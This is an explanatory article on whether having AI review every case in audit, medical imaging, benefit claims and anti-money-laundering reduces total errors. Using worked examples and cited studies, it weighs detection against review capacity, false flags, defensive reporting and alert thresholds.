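# Does AI review of every case reduce errors? Detection, workload and responsibility

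## What it means for AI to review every case

Blanket review is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to examine every case in a population, such as a hospital's scans, a bank's payments, a company's ledger entries or the claims on a benefit system. This includes cases that no person would have checked. Some cases contain an error, a disease or an offence that nobody has noticed. Organisations have long knowingly accepted this because they lacked the staff to check everything, but that limit no longer applies when software can read a document for about a cent.

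The AI flags cases that may contain what the organisation is looking for. A flag that the system pushes to a person is an alert. A flag corrects nothing by itself. Someone has to open the case, decide whether the flag is right and, if it is, call the patient back, report the customer or change the payment. Researchers, auditors and regulators disagree about whether total errors fall once AI reviews every case, and much of the disagreement is about this human work.

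### How people checked before

Auditors of company accounts take samples. International auditing rules, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board publishes as *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), define sampling as applying audit procedures to less than 100% of the items in a population, with every item having a chance of selection. The auditor then projects the errors found in the sample onto the rest. If sampled invoices worth £1 million overstate sales by £10,000, a simple projection gives an overstatement of about £500,000 for £50 million of similar invoices. This estimates the total error, but errors in invoices outside the sample remain uncorrected unless the result is bad enough for the auditor to ask management to look for them.

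The same rules separate sampling risk, the chance that the sample misleads because it differs from the whole, from non-sampling risk, the chance that the auditor picks the wrong procedure or misreads the evidence. Reading every item eliminates sampling risk but does not change non-sampling risk. The rules have always allowed auditors to test every item when they expect a lot of misstatement. This is not the usual practice, according to ACCA's *Audit sampling*, a guide for accountancy students.

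Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measures errors in benefit payments in much the same way. For the financial year ending 2026, specially trained staff reviewed a random sample of 3,998 claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. That was 0.07% of claimants, according to the department's *Background information and methodology note*.

Medical imaging is different because a person already reads every scan, so AI is an extra reader. Most scans have one reader, a radiologist, but breast screening programmes in Europe commonly use two, who settle disagreements by consensus or by calling in a third. An evidence review by the European Commission (2019) cites a finding that double reading caught 32% more small invasive cancers (under 15 mm) than single reading at first screenings, and 73% more at later rounds. So another reading can find a lot even when someone has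 already looked at the scan.

Banks have long used software to check every transaction, but the rules it applies are crude. Typical rules, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, flag cash transactions above $10,000, those between $7,000 and $10,000, or a series of $3,000 transactions that adds up to $30,000 in 15 days. The document is part of the manual for US bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators. Staff research whatever the rules flag, decide whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report, and record why. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes analysts having to decide quickly whether each alert is harmless, needs further monitoring or should go to a full investigation. Most banks still rely mainly on rules of this kind, which produce many false alarms, according to *BlazingAML* (2026), a paper on detecting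 money laundering. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that passes through it.

### Cheap reading, expensive flags

*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which OpenAI's language models proofread 1,000 real hospital radiology reports, the written texts that go with scans, for mistakes such as contradictions. Physicians then checked every report the models flagged. In the simplest set-up, running the models on all 1,000 reports cost $9.72. They flagged 192 reports, which cost $576 to check at an assumed fee of $3 each, and only 12 of those contained a real error.

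A three-step version, in which a model re-examined the candidate errors before any person saw them, flagged 88 reports, 14 of which had real errors. Computing cost $5.58 and checking the flags cost $264. All but about $4 of the roughly $316 this version saved came from having fewer flags to check.

A check can cost far more than three dollars. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, covers Targeted Case Review, a DWP programme that rechecks existing Universal Credit claims. An outside contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 claims for about £42 million, or about £270 each. Agents across the programme averaged 1.07 reviews a day in 2024–25, because each review involves asking the claimant for documents, reading them and then interviewing the claimant by telephone.

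Estimates of the staff time needed to report suspected money laundering differ widely. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, estimated 1.98 hours per report in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024). Banks that answered an industry survey estimated 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Banks have an interest in a high number, but FinCEN's figure leaves out the work of reviewing alerts, which AI review of every case would multiply.

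Review capacity is the number of cases that people can examine properly in a given period. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human oversight of AI output, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Beyond this limit, some items go unreviewed or each gets less care. When AI reviews every case, V is the number of flags, and an organisation can now increase it greatly for a few dollars while L and C stay the same.

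*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) illustrates how far a system's flags can exceed what reviewers can handle. Simple rules flagged about 1,066 of every 10,000 transactions. At a hypothetical million transactions a day and 20 minutes per alert, analysts would need 35,533 hours a day to review them, or nearly 6,000 people with six productive hours each. That volume would have to be overstated by a factor of a hundred or more before a modest team could handle the alerts. The paper's machine-learning system, set to flag only when fairly sure, produced a workload that a small team could handle on the same volume. AI review of every case can therefore reduce the number of flags where it replaces crude rules, but it can only add flags where nobody checked before.

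### Base rate and yield

How many flags are real depends on the AI and also, heavily, on how common errors are to begin with. Four terms are enough to work it out:

- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that really contain the thing looked for.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real errors that the AI flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of error-free cases that the AI leaves unflagged.
- **Yield** is the share of reviewed cases that turn out to be real. For flags, medical researchers call it positive predictive value and computer scientists call it precision.

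For flags, the formula is:

yield = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all cases in which the AI flags a real error. The denominator adds the share with false flags. When errors are rare, even a low rate of false flags among the many error-free cases can produce far more false flags than real ones. Kim and colleagues point out that when 1% of cases contain errors, a highly sensitive model with 90% specificity raises about ten false flags for every real error.

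People who watch computer networks for intruders met this problem early. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it as the base-rate fallacy, and cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

Flags can be useful even when their yield is low. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which pool all the studies on a question, have to screen thousands of abstracts to find the few that belong. In *TiAb Review Plugin*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026) ran a language model over five such collections, in which 0.5% to 2% of records were relevant. The model found 94% to 100% of the relevant records. Only 2% to 15% of the records it flagged were relevant, but reviewers could still leave 49% to 88% of all records unread.

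### One million benefit claims

Suppose a benefit office has one million claims, of which 5,000 contain an error, a base rate of 0.5%. Staff can review 20,000 claims in the period, and they correct 80% of the errors in the claims they open.

If they pick 20,000 claims at random, they will open about 100 with errors and correct 80.

Now the office runs an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity over all one million claims. The AI flags 4,500 of the 5,000 real errors and 5% of the 995,000 correct claims, which is 49,750. That makes 54,250 flags with a yield of 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve are false. Staff cannot open them all. If they take 20,000 flags at random, they will find about 1,659 real errors and correct about 1,327.

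| | 20,000 claims at random | 20,000 of the AI's flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors the AI flags | none | 4,500 |
| Real errors in the claims staff open | 100 | 1,659 |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 1,327 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 4,920 | 3,673 |

Checking the AI's flags has a yield of only 8.3%, but it corrects more than sixteen times as many errors as random checking does with the same staff. A yield should be compared with that of the work staff would otherwise do. A random sample's yield equals the base rate, so checking flags does better whenever the AI flags a larger share of real errors than of correct claims. Here it flags 90% of real errors and 5% of correct claims.

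Random checking is a weak baseline, however. An office whose experienced staff already choose their cases well could catch fewer errors if it replaced those cases with the AI's flags, a problem known as crowding out. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because people who see eleven false flags for every real one may start checking less carefully (alert fatigue).

Errors are also rare in the example. DWP found something incorrect in 24% of the Universal Credit claims in its random sample for 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office. The same AI would have a yield of about 85% on a population with that error rate.

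### Flagged, corrected and left over

The office in the example could truthfully announce that its AI flagged 4,500 errors, or 90% of them, but the office corrected 1,327. The remaining 3,673 are residual errors, meaning real errors left uncorrected after both AI and human review. The AI never flagged 500 of these, nobody had time to open another 2,841 that it did flag, and staff opened the last 332 but failed to fix them.

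When errors are rare and staff are too few to review every flag, removing false flags does far more good than catching the last few missed errors. If the office's AI had perfect sensitivity, the 500 missed errors would be flagged, but staff would not open most of those flags, and corrections would rise only from 1,327 to about 1,461. If sensitivity stayed at 90% and specificity rose from 95% to 99%, the total would fall to 14,450 flags. Staff could then open every flag, correct 3,600 errors, and have capacity for 5,550 more reviews. Ndichu and colleagues propose tracking the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. That rate is 63% in the original example and zero when specificity is 99%.

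Residual errors determine whether total errors have fallen, and they are the hardest of these quantities to observe. In Naito's notation, if each of V items has a probability p of containing an error and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the institution sees V × p × d errors and never sees the other V × p × (1 − d). In the study of radiology reports, the physicians read only the reports that the models flagged. The yield is therefore known, but the number of errors in the 912 reports that the best version did not flag is unknown, and so is that version's sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, somebody has to read cases that the AI did not flag, which is one good reason to keep reviewing a random sample after blanket review begins.

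Errors also differ in size, so the number corrected is an imperfect guide to the harm avoided. Targeted Case Review illustrates this, although simple rules, rather than AI, choose most of its cases. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that agents reviewed 923,630 claims in 2024–25 and found 187,800 incorrect, or 20%. That is below the 24% in the department's random sample. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the programme targets larger errors while the random sample counts anything over 10p. That is plausible, and it would mean that a programme can find fewer errors per review and still prevent more loss. The 20% also includes claimants whom DWP had underpaid, and correcting those errors benefits the claimants but doesn't save the government money.

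The savings figure depends partly on an estimate and on when savings are counted. DWP counts the overpayments it detects plus those it estimates would have followed if nobody had stepped in, based on how long each would have continued. The programme's savings for 2024–25 are £901 million if they are credited to the month in which agents found the errors, but £478 million if they are credited to the months in which the money would have gone out, with the rest appearing in later years.

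The harm avoided has to be weighed against the harm that false flags do to people whose cases were in order. Since 2022 DWP has also used a machine-learning model to pick out risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. The department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. It also found that the model referred too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud that caseworkers then confirmed. A referral requires the claimant to find and send more evidence, and the median delay to payment was one day.

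## Four views of what blanket review does

When the benefit office in the example let AI read every claim, it corrected more than sixteen times as many errors with the same staff, but still left nearly three-quarters of all errors uncorrected. People who disagree about blanket review usually each focus on one part of a result like this. Auditors and doctors who favour it point to the errors that a sample would have missed. Investigators and clinicians who receive the flags point to the errors that nobody has time to look at. Lawyers and compliance staff ask who is to blame for those errors. Operations researchers, who study how work moves through organisations with limited staff, say the outcome depends on adjustable settings.

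### Errors that a sample never reaches

The case for reviewing everything is easiest to see in audit, because auditors deliberately leave most entries unread. *The end of sampling?*, an unsigned article in the British trade publication Accountancy Age, likens sampling to "looking through a keyhole when the whole door is open". In its example, one of Britain's ten largest audit firms used to sample a manufacturer's capital spending only above a threshold. When the auditors tested the whole year's register, they found that a configuration error had caused the client's system to record some cheaper purchases as long-term assets when they belonged in that year's costs.

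This example suits blanket review very well. The error was systematic, so one change to the software could stop it recurring, and the flags created little extra work. It is weaker evidence against sampling, because the old procedure never selected cheap purchases. A random sample of the whole register might have found the pattern too.

Miklos Vasarhelyi, who directed an accounting research centre at Rutgers University, was making the broader argument more than a decade ago. In Journal of Accountancy's *Data analytics helps auditors gain deep insight* (2015), he described companies as worried about being "underassured", with a big layer of technology between managers and their data. A white paper he co-wrote noted that software could test 100% of a population and recommended that auditors use this to give more assurance at a similar cost, rather than the same assurance for less. James Comito,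 then head of professional standards at the audit firm Mayer Hoffman McCann, was also enthusiastic but cautioned that when the figures differ from what the auditor expected, there is still "more investigative work that the auditor has to do".

The medical argument for blanket review starts with what people miss in scans they have already read. In *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.*, the cardiologist Eric Topol cites a US National Cancer Institute estimate that mammograms miss 20% of breast cancers. American radiologists are in short supply, and a single radiologist usually reads each of the country's more than 40 million mammograms a year. Software does not tire towards the end of a long list, and Topol believes it can also detect things in an image that humans cannot. In a Swedish randomised trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, without a significant rise in recalls,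 and their reading work fell by 44%. Topol also raises the argument that it might be unethical to enrol more women in trials that deny some of them AI support.

Topol concedes that, of the AI systems now reading mammograms, only the one in the Swedish trial had passed such a rigorous test, and that nobody had shown that AI reading improves survival. He also concedes that patients at the one large American network that offered it paid $40 extra, and that doctors have no standard protocol for a high-risk result when AI estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a normal mammogram. UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution on AI in mammography* reports that Joann Elmore, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, co-wrote a warning that an earlier generation of computer-assisted mammography had led to more false positives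 and over-treatment.

Blanket review reduces total errors in this way only if the errors leave a trace in the records the AI reads, they are worth correcting, and somebody corrects them. Breast screening comes closer to meeting these conditions than most fields because recall clinics and treatment services are already in place to follow up scans. Audits also come closer when one fault explains hundreds of exceptions. The case for blanket review is weaker where every flag needs its own investigation.

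### Findings that nobody can act on

A doctor gains little from learning that a patient might have cancer if the patient can't get a biopsy. Sumant Ranji, the physician who directs CODEX, a centre for the study of diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, goes further in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*: "AI might get you a quicker ..."

The evidence for this comes from a study that did not involve AI. Sean Mann and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, studied eight regions of Britain's National Health Service that took part in a large trial of a blood test for many cancers. Nearly two million patients in those regions had tests for suspected cancer of the head and neck, lung or upper gut during the trial. In the first year, delayed diagnoses of these cancers were more common there than in 13 regions outside the trial, even after the researchers adjusted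 for staffing and bed numbers. Ranji attributes the delays to crowding out, because people with a positive blood test joined the same queue for scanners, specialists and biopsies as other patients, and more than 90% of people British doctors refer for suspected cancer do not have it. This explanation is plausible, but applying it to AI assumes that AI-assisted diagnosis leads to more testing, and Ranji acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether it does.

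Extra work can also make ordinary work worse. In *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026) describe radiologists as already working at or near their maximum, so each low-value scan takes time from another patient's scan. Between 15% and 30% of imaging tests turn up an unexpected finding unrelated to the patient's complaint. In a survey of 376 American specialists in internal medicine, 86.7% said that such findings had harmed their patients, far more often psychologically than physically. Software that looked for every disease in every scan would produce many more such findings.

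Officials in New Mexico who receive child sexual abuse reports from Meta, the owner of Facebook, testified that many were "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025 and about 21.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions, according to a congressional letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a finding by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports. An unopened report might still help an investigator who searches for that customer later, so the figure is only a rough guide to the reports' usefulness.

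Nicholas Anthony (2026), a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House committee that suspicious activity reports routinely flag innocent-looking behaviour. Anthony counted only 275 Internal Revenue Service investigations that began with a tip from these reports. Other agencies also use the reports, so the number understates their value. Anthony also points to a harm that counts of investigations leave out, the closure of some banks in towns near the Mexican border, where customers make more cross-border payments and therefore cost more to monitor.

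All of this assumes that review capacity stays roughly fixed and that new flags enter the same queue as the cases people would have found without the AI. Each false flag then takes somebody else's place in it. Much of the argument no longer applies if an organisation hires more reviewers, or if the AI puts urgent cases first or takes routine work off the queue, as in the Swedish trial.

### Proof that somebody looked

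Overload does not explain why organisations keep producing flags that nobody uses. One possible reason is that a flag protects whoever passes it on. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, gives the banks' account in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. Its members extend their monitoring to cover every known warning sign because they believe supervisors expect it, even where their own data show that a check almost never leads to anything. They also make sure that a new system catches every case that led to a report under the old one, which the group calls "no SAR/STR left behind" (SARs and STRs are suspicious activity and suspicious transaction reports). And they report transactions that set off a warning sign whenever they cannot fully verify that they were legitimate. Filing such a report removes the bank's regulatory risk but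 is unlikely to give the police useful information.

Members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) made the same complaint about "defensive reporting" in a letter to FinCEN, and put the yearly cost of compliance at $59 billion. At the New Mexico trial, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, blamed federal law for the company's large number of reports. Banks, lawmakers who want lighter rules and a company on trial all have reasons to say this. But their account fits the incentives, since a company can be penalized for missing a criminal, while a useless report mostly takes up the time of the police who have to read it.

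Doctors respond to similar incentives. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which fear of liability motivated 38% of CT scans of trauma patients. Those scans changed the care of only 2.2% of the patients who had them.

Blanket review adds to this pressure by creating a record. A radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow at the edge of a scan can argue that any reasonable colleague might have done the same. That defence is much weaker once software has flagged the shadow. The ACR Bulletin, the magazine of the American College of Radiology, assumes that a radiologist would have to review an unexpected finding flagged by AI. Naito assumes that responsibility for errors stays with the human reviewers or the organisation that deploys the AI, so neither can meet a duty to review by pointing to the software. Scholars of accountability use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame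 for a system they barely control.

A record of flags can also help people justify what they do. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, examines Chicago's use of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones whose software picks out possible gunshots for the company's staff to confirm. Between January 2020 and May 2021 the system sent 50,176 alerts, nearly a hundred a day. Police responded to all of them and documented evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. Gunfire does not always leave evidence, so the share of alerts that were real could be higher. The company reports 97% accuracy, based on feedback from its customers.

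The city's inspector general then searched police stop records and found 1,366 that mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert. Investigators read a random sample of 72. In ten, officers cited the area's general history of alerts as a reason for stopping or frisking someone, and only one of the ten led to an arrest. If the sample is typical, officers did this in about 190 of the 1,366 stops. Nobody had designed the system for that purpose. Joh uses "substitution myth", a term from research on aircraft cockpits, for the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

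The bank's report and the police officer's reference to past alerts are useful to the people who make them whether or not the original flag was right, so a low yield gives them little reason to cut back. That incentive would change if supervisors and courts judged an organisation by the errors that remain rather than by whether it looked for them. American food benefits are moving in that direction. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate comes from random samples of cases that state auditors investigate in depth, so flags don't help a state unless its staff act on them.

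### Thresholds, capacity and follow-up

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how states could use AI to stay below that threshold in SNAP, the federal food benefit programme. Some states already use statistical models to score how likely each case is to contain an error, and experienced staff check the riskiest cases before benefits are paid. The score does not identify which part of a case may be wrong. In the simulation, staff need ten minutes to check each part and have a 50% chance of fixing whatever is wrong there. The AI system reads the documents in every case and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip. Staff take five minutes to check each flag and fix 80% of the real errors they check.

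Under the main assumptions, reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. In the combined version, staff open all the flagged cases first and then the unflagged ones, both in order of risk. They need to check unflagged cases too because AI cannot detect a job that the claimant never mentioned, whereas a risk score can at least suggest that a household resembles others that left something out.

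The advantage persisted across a wide range of assumptions, but the system is hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood notes that the ability of generative AI to find these errors is largely unproven, and the simulation assumes that 80% of flags identify real errors. At that yield, staff would spend about eight minutes on flags for each error they correct, compared with about 75 minutes at the 8.3% yield in the benefit-office example.

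A more general treatment comes from Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. In their worked example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for a service unprompted and a 60% chance after a flag. An AI ranks all of them perfectly by need, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. If more people ask than the service has places for, it chooses among them at random. Treating each score as the chance that a person really needs the service gives these averages:

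| People the AI flags | Requests | In need and served, with 10 places | In need and served, with 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 30 | 25 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| Top 40 | 30 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60 | 40 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| All 100 | 60 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 places, it is best to flag 60 people, which fills every place. With 10 places, it is best to flag about 30, although flagging 40 does almost as well. Flagging everybody when there are 10 places does no more good than flagging nobody, because the ten people served are a random draw from the whole population. The AI scores all 100 people in every row, and only the threshold for a flag changes. Advocates who point to missed cases and clinicians who complain of overload could both be right if the advocates' workplaces have spare places and the clinicians' do not.

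Assuming that a service chooses at random among the people who ask is harsh, because a service that can take the neediest first loses less. Chan and colleagues found that their rule for setting the threshold still worked well when staff gave some priority to high scores. They also ran a simulation based on data from eight New York hospitals that use an early warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. The model with the better overall accuracy score was sometimes the worse choice, by as much as 22.8%, because the score averages over many thresholds and a hospital uses only some of them.

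For any of this to help, somebody has to know how much capacity there is, be free to move the threshold, and accept that some real cases will go unflagged. A bank that feels bound to keep finding everything its old system reported isn't free to move the threshold. Defensive reporting may therefore be a bigger obstacle to good design than overload, because overloaded staff would usually welcome a higher threshold.

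### Six points in dispute

People who hold these views differ on six questions that evidence could help to settle.

- Do new finds reduce residual errors? Correcting a wrong benefit payment plainly does. A newly found cancer is harder to count, because some cancers would never have harmed the patient. Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* warns that AI could increase such overdiagnosis even if it reduced false positives. Perry Pickhardt, a radiologist at the University of Wisconsin, takes a milder view of extra findings in RSNA's *When to respond to incidental findings*, from the Radiological Society of North America. Many chance findings in the abdomen do harm only when they set off needless tests, and Pickhardt regards deliberate screening for other conditions on an existing scan as a different practice.

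- Is finding or acting the bottleneck? Topol thinks that the main loss in breast screening comes from cancers that readers miss, and Ranji looks to the shortage of scanners and specialists further along. The answer could differ between steps in the same hospital, so that AI shortens the queue for a reading and lengthens the one for a biopsy.

- Does checking stay careful? Naito cites evidence on patent examiners, whose promotions cut the hours they have for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that reviewers will let more AI output through unchecked as a queue grows, because each minute of checking delays everything behind it. Radiologists in German breast screening spent less time on scans that AI had tagged as normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of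 AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. That could be a sensible use of their time or a lapse in attention.

- Can organisations cut flags safely? The Wolfsberg Group would give up some of the cases that older systems caught in exchange for more useful reports, and the lawmakers who complain about volume also want banks to use more AI. In a test of 14 AI models on money-laundering investigations, the best passed 43%, as Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports. That is too low to let software close alerts alone, although ranking alerts for a person to investigate is an easier task than investigating them.

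- Who answers for a flag? *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue* (2026), a review of what else doctors can measure on existing scans, recommends that hospitals settle this before they start. They should name the person who verifies a measurement, the one who tells the patient, the one who can order further tests and the one who records that follow-up took place. People who think that review mainly moves blame would ask whether those four also get the time to do it.

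- How would anyone know whether total errors had fallen? In the German screening study, the AI warned radiologists when they had passed a scan that it rated as suspicious, and they could reject the warning. Whether those rejections prevented needless recalls or missed cancers will become clearer only after two to three years of follow-up. Banks often test for missed cases by lowering an alert threshold slightly, for example by 10%, and looking at what appears. The Wolfsberg Group doubts that such small changes reveal much.

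## When extra flags help and when they crowd out better work

The benefit office in the example corrected 1,327 errors by opening 20,000 of the AI's 54,250 flags at random, compared with 80 when it opened 20,000 claims at random. But few offices choose claims at random. Suppose its experienced reviewers already knew where errors tend to turn up, such as in claims from people who had just changed jobs, and one in ten of the 20,000 claims they opened contained an error. They would find 2,000 errors and correct 1,600. If the office then told them to work through the AI's flags instead, only 8.3% of the claims they opened would contain an error, and they would correct 273 fewer errors than before, even though the AI had flagged 4,500 of the 5,000 errors.

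An AI that is stricter about what it flags does better. With 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it flags 3,000 real errors and 9,950 correct claims. Staff can review all 12,950 flags, correct 2,400 errors and still have time for 7,050 more reviews.

| What staff open | Flags raised | Yield | Errors corrected | Reviews to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 claims they choose themselves | none | 10% | 1,600 | none |
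| 20,000 flags at random (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 54,250 | 8.3% | 1,327 | none |
| Every flag (60% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 12,950 | 23.2% | 2,400 | 7,050 |

The stricter AI misses 2,000 errors and the looser one misses 500, but staff never open most of what the looser one finds. The two could be the same AI set to different thresholds, since raising the score needed to trigger a flag usually lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

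Staff could spend the 7,050 spare reviews on claims they would have picked themselves. Fewer than 10% of these will contain an error, because the AI has already flagged many of the errors among staff's picks. If it flags 60% of them, as it does elsewhere, about 4.3% of the remaining picks contain an error. Staff would correct about 240 more errors, for a total of roughly 2,640.

### The break-even rule

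Flags reduce residual errors when an hour spent on them corrects more errors than an hour of the work they replace. For either kind of work:

errors corrected per hour = yield × share of opened errors that staff fix ÷ hours per review

If a flagged claim takes as long to review as any other, and staff fix the same share of the errors in the claims they open, then whether the AI helps depends only on the yields. The office gains from the AI if its flags yield more than 10%.

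The looser AI falls just short of that. At 90% sensitivity it would need a specificity of about 95.9% to break even, and it has 95%. With its current accuracy, it would break even if 0.61% of claims contained errors instead of 0.5%. An office can't judge margins this small from a supplier's accuracy figures. It has to measure the yield of the AI's flags on its own claims. It also has to measure the yield of its existing reviews, which many organisations have never recorded.

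The 10% is also an average, and the rule applies to the particular reviews that flags replace. Suppose half the claims staff choose have a yield of 16% and the other half 4%. The office should keep the better half and give only the other 10,000 reviews to flags. After allowing for flags on claims that staff have already opened, it would correct about 1,750 errors, more than with either the old method or the full switch.

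Alert fatigue might also reduce the share of opened errors that staff fix. With the stricter AI, that share could fall from 80% to as low as 54%, and staff would still correct more than the 1,600 errors they corrected without it.

If the office hires extra reviewers, the flags displace no other work, and any yield above zero lowers the number of remaining errors. The extra reviews still have to be worth their cost. At a yield of 8.3%, staff open about 15 claims for each error they correct. If each review costs £270, as in DWP's Targeted Case Review, correcting one error costs about £4,070, which is more than many benefit errors are worth. With the stricter AI, it costs about £1,460.

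An organisation with money to spend can buy more review capacity or a better AI. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines this trade-off in public programmes that use predictions to find the people in greatest need. Its mathematical analysis and real-world case study both indicate that better prediction is not always the most valuable improvement. In the benefit office, the better choice depends on the AI it starts with. With the looser AI, raising specificity from 95% to 96% corrects about 300 more errors, as many as 4,500 extra reviews would. With the stricter AI, staff already open every flag, so extra reviewers would have no more to open, but raising sensitivity from 60% to 70% would correct another 400 errors.

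### How many people to flag

In the benefit office, a claim gets a review only if staff choose it. Hospitals and student advice services are different because some people arrive without a flag. A nurse may ask a colleague to look at a patient the software did not flag, and a student may book an appointment unprompted. Chan and colleagues built their model for these services, and it also allows for people ignoring flags.

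The model has four inputs. N is the number of people, and M is the number of places the service has. An unflagged person asks for the service with probability p₀, and a flag raises that probability by Δ. If the service flags a share f of the people, starting with the highest scores, then on average:

requests = N × (p₀ + Δ × f)

The service fills one place per request, up to M places, and chooses among requests at random when there are more than M. The benefit is the number of places filled multiplied by the average need of the people who get them, where need is the probability that a person requires the service.

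This creates two opposite ways to lose benefit. If the service flags too few people, places stand empty. If it flags too many, people with little need take places from people with more. Chan and colleagues calculate a threshold for each problem:

- The capacity-matching threshold flags just enough people to fill the places. The share it flags is f = (M/N − p₀) ÷ Δ.
- The score-optimal threshold makes the average need of the people who ask as high as possible. It keeps flagging as long as the next person's need is above the average among people who are already asking, and stops when it is not.

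The best threshold is provably the lower of the two, which flags more people. The proof replaces the random number of requests with its average, so it is exact only for very large groups. It also assumes that a higher score always means a higher average need.

The 100-person example shows why filling the places is not enough. As before, 10% of people ask unprompted, 60% ask after a flag, the AI ranks everyone perfectly and need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the service now has 20 places.

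| People flagged | Requests | Places filled | In need and served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30 | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40 | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 20 people brings in exactly enough requests to fill the 20 places, but flagging 30 does slightly better. With 20 flagged, eight of the 20 requests come from unflagged people, whose average need is only 0.4. With 30 flagged, unflagged people make seven of the 25 requests, so they get fewer of the places in a random draw. The improvement stops at about 29 people flagged. After that, each newly flagged person's need is below 0.71, the average among those asking, so flagging more people lowers the average.

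For this group, a service with fewer than about 25 places should flag 29 people, however few places it has. With more places it should flag enough people to fill them, and with 60 it should flag everyone. The difference between flagging 29 people and flagging only enough to fill the places is tiny at 20 places but large at ten. Ten people will ask unprompted, which is enough to fill ten places, so the capacity-matching threshold flags nobody and the service reaches an average of 5.0 people in need instead of 7.1.

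When nobody requests a review unprompted, the threshold that matches flags to review capacity is always best. This applies to the benefit office, which receives no requests for review. If the two AIs in its table are one system with two settings, and staff have no better claims to open on their own initiative, the office should choose a setting in between that raises about 20,000 flags. That would correct at least 2,400 errors, the number corrected at the stricter setting.

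How many people a service should flag also depends on who asks for help unprompted. It can flag fewer if the neediest people tend to come forward by themselves, but if they tend to stay away, it should lower the threshold to reach them before other people take the places. Chan and colleagues found both effects in simulations that varied the link between need and asking. A hospital whose staff already notice the sickest patients therefore gains less from a long list of flags than one whose staff often miss those patients.

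These results depend heavily on the random draw. If a service always serves the highest-scoring people who ask, extra flags only add candidates, and Chan and colleagues found that flagging everybody can then be best. That finding depends on people responding to a flag just as readily when everyone has one, which seems unlikely for a nurse with 200 alerts. No fixed threshold was best at every degree of priority between a random draw and a strict ranking.

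### Sepsis alerts on a hospital shift

Chan and colleagues ran their sepsis simulation on records of 85,160 stays at the eight New York hospitals, which were considering a new way to trigger alerts. In the simulation, a physician assistant is responsible for 200 patients during an eight-hour shift and has time to check between 10 and 100 of them. If there is time, a flagged patient has a 60% chance of being checked and an unflagged patient has a 10% chance. The measure of success is the number of patients with sepsis who start treatment within the shift.

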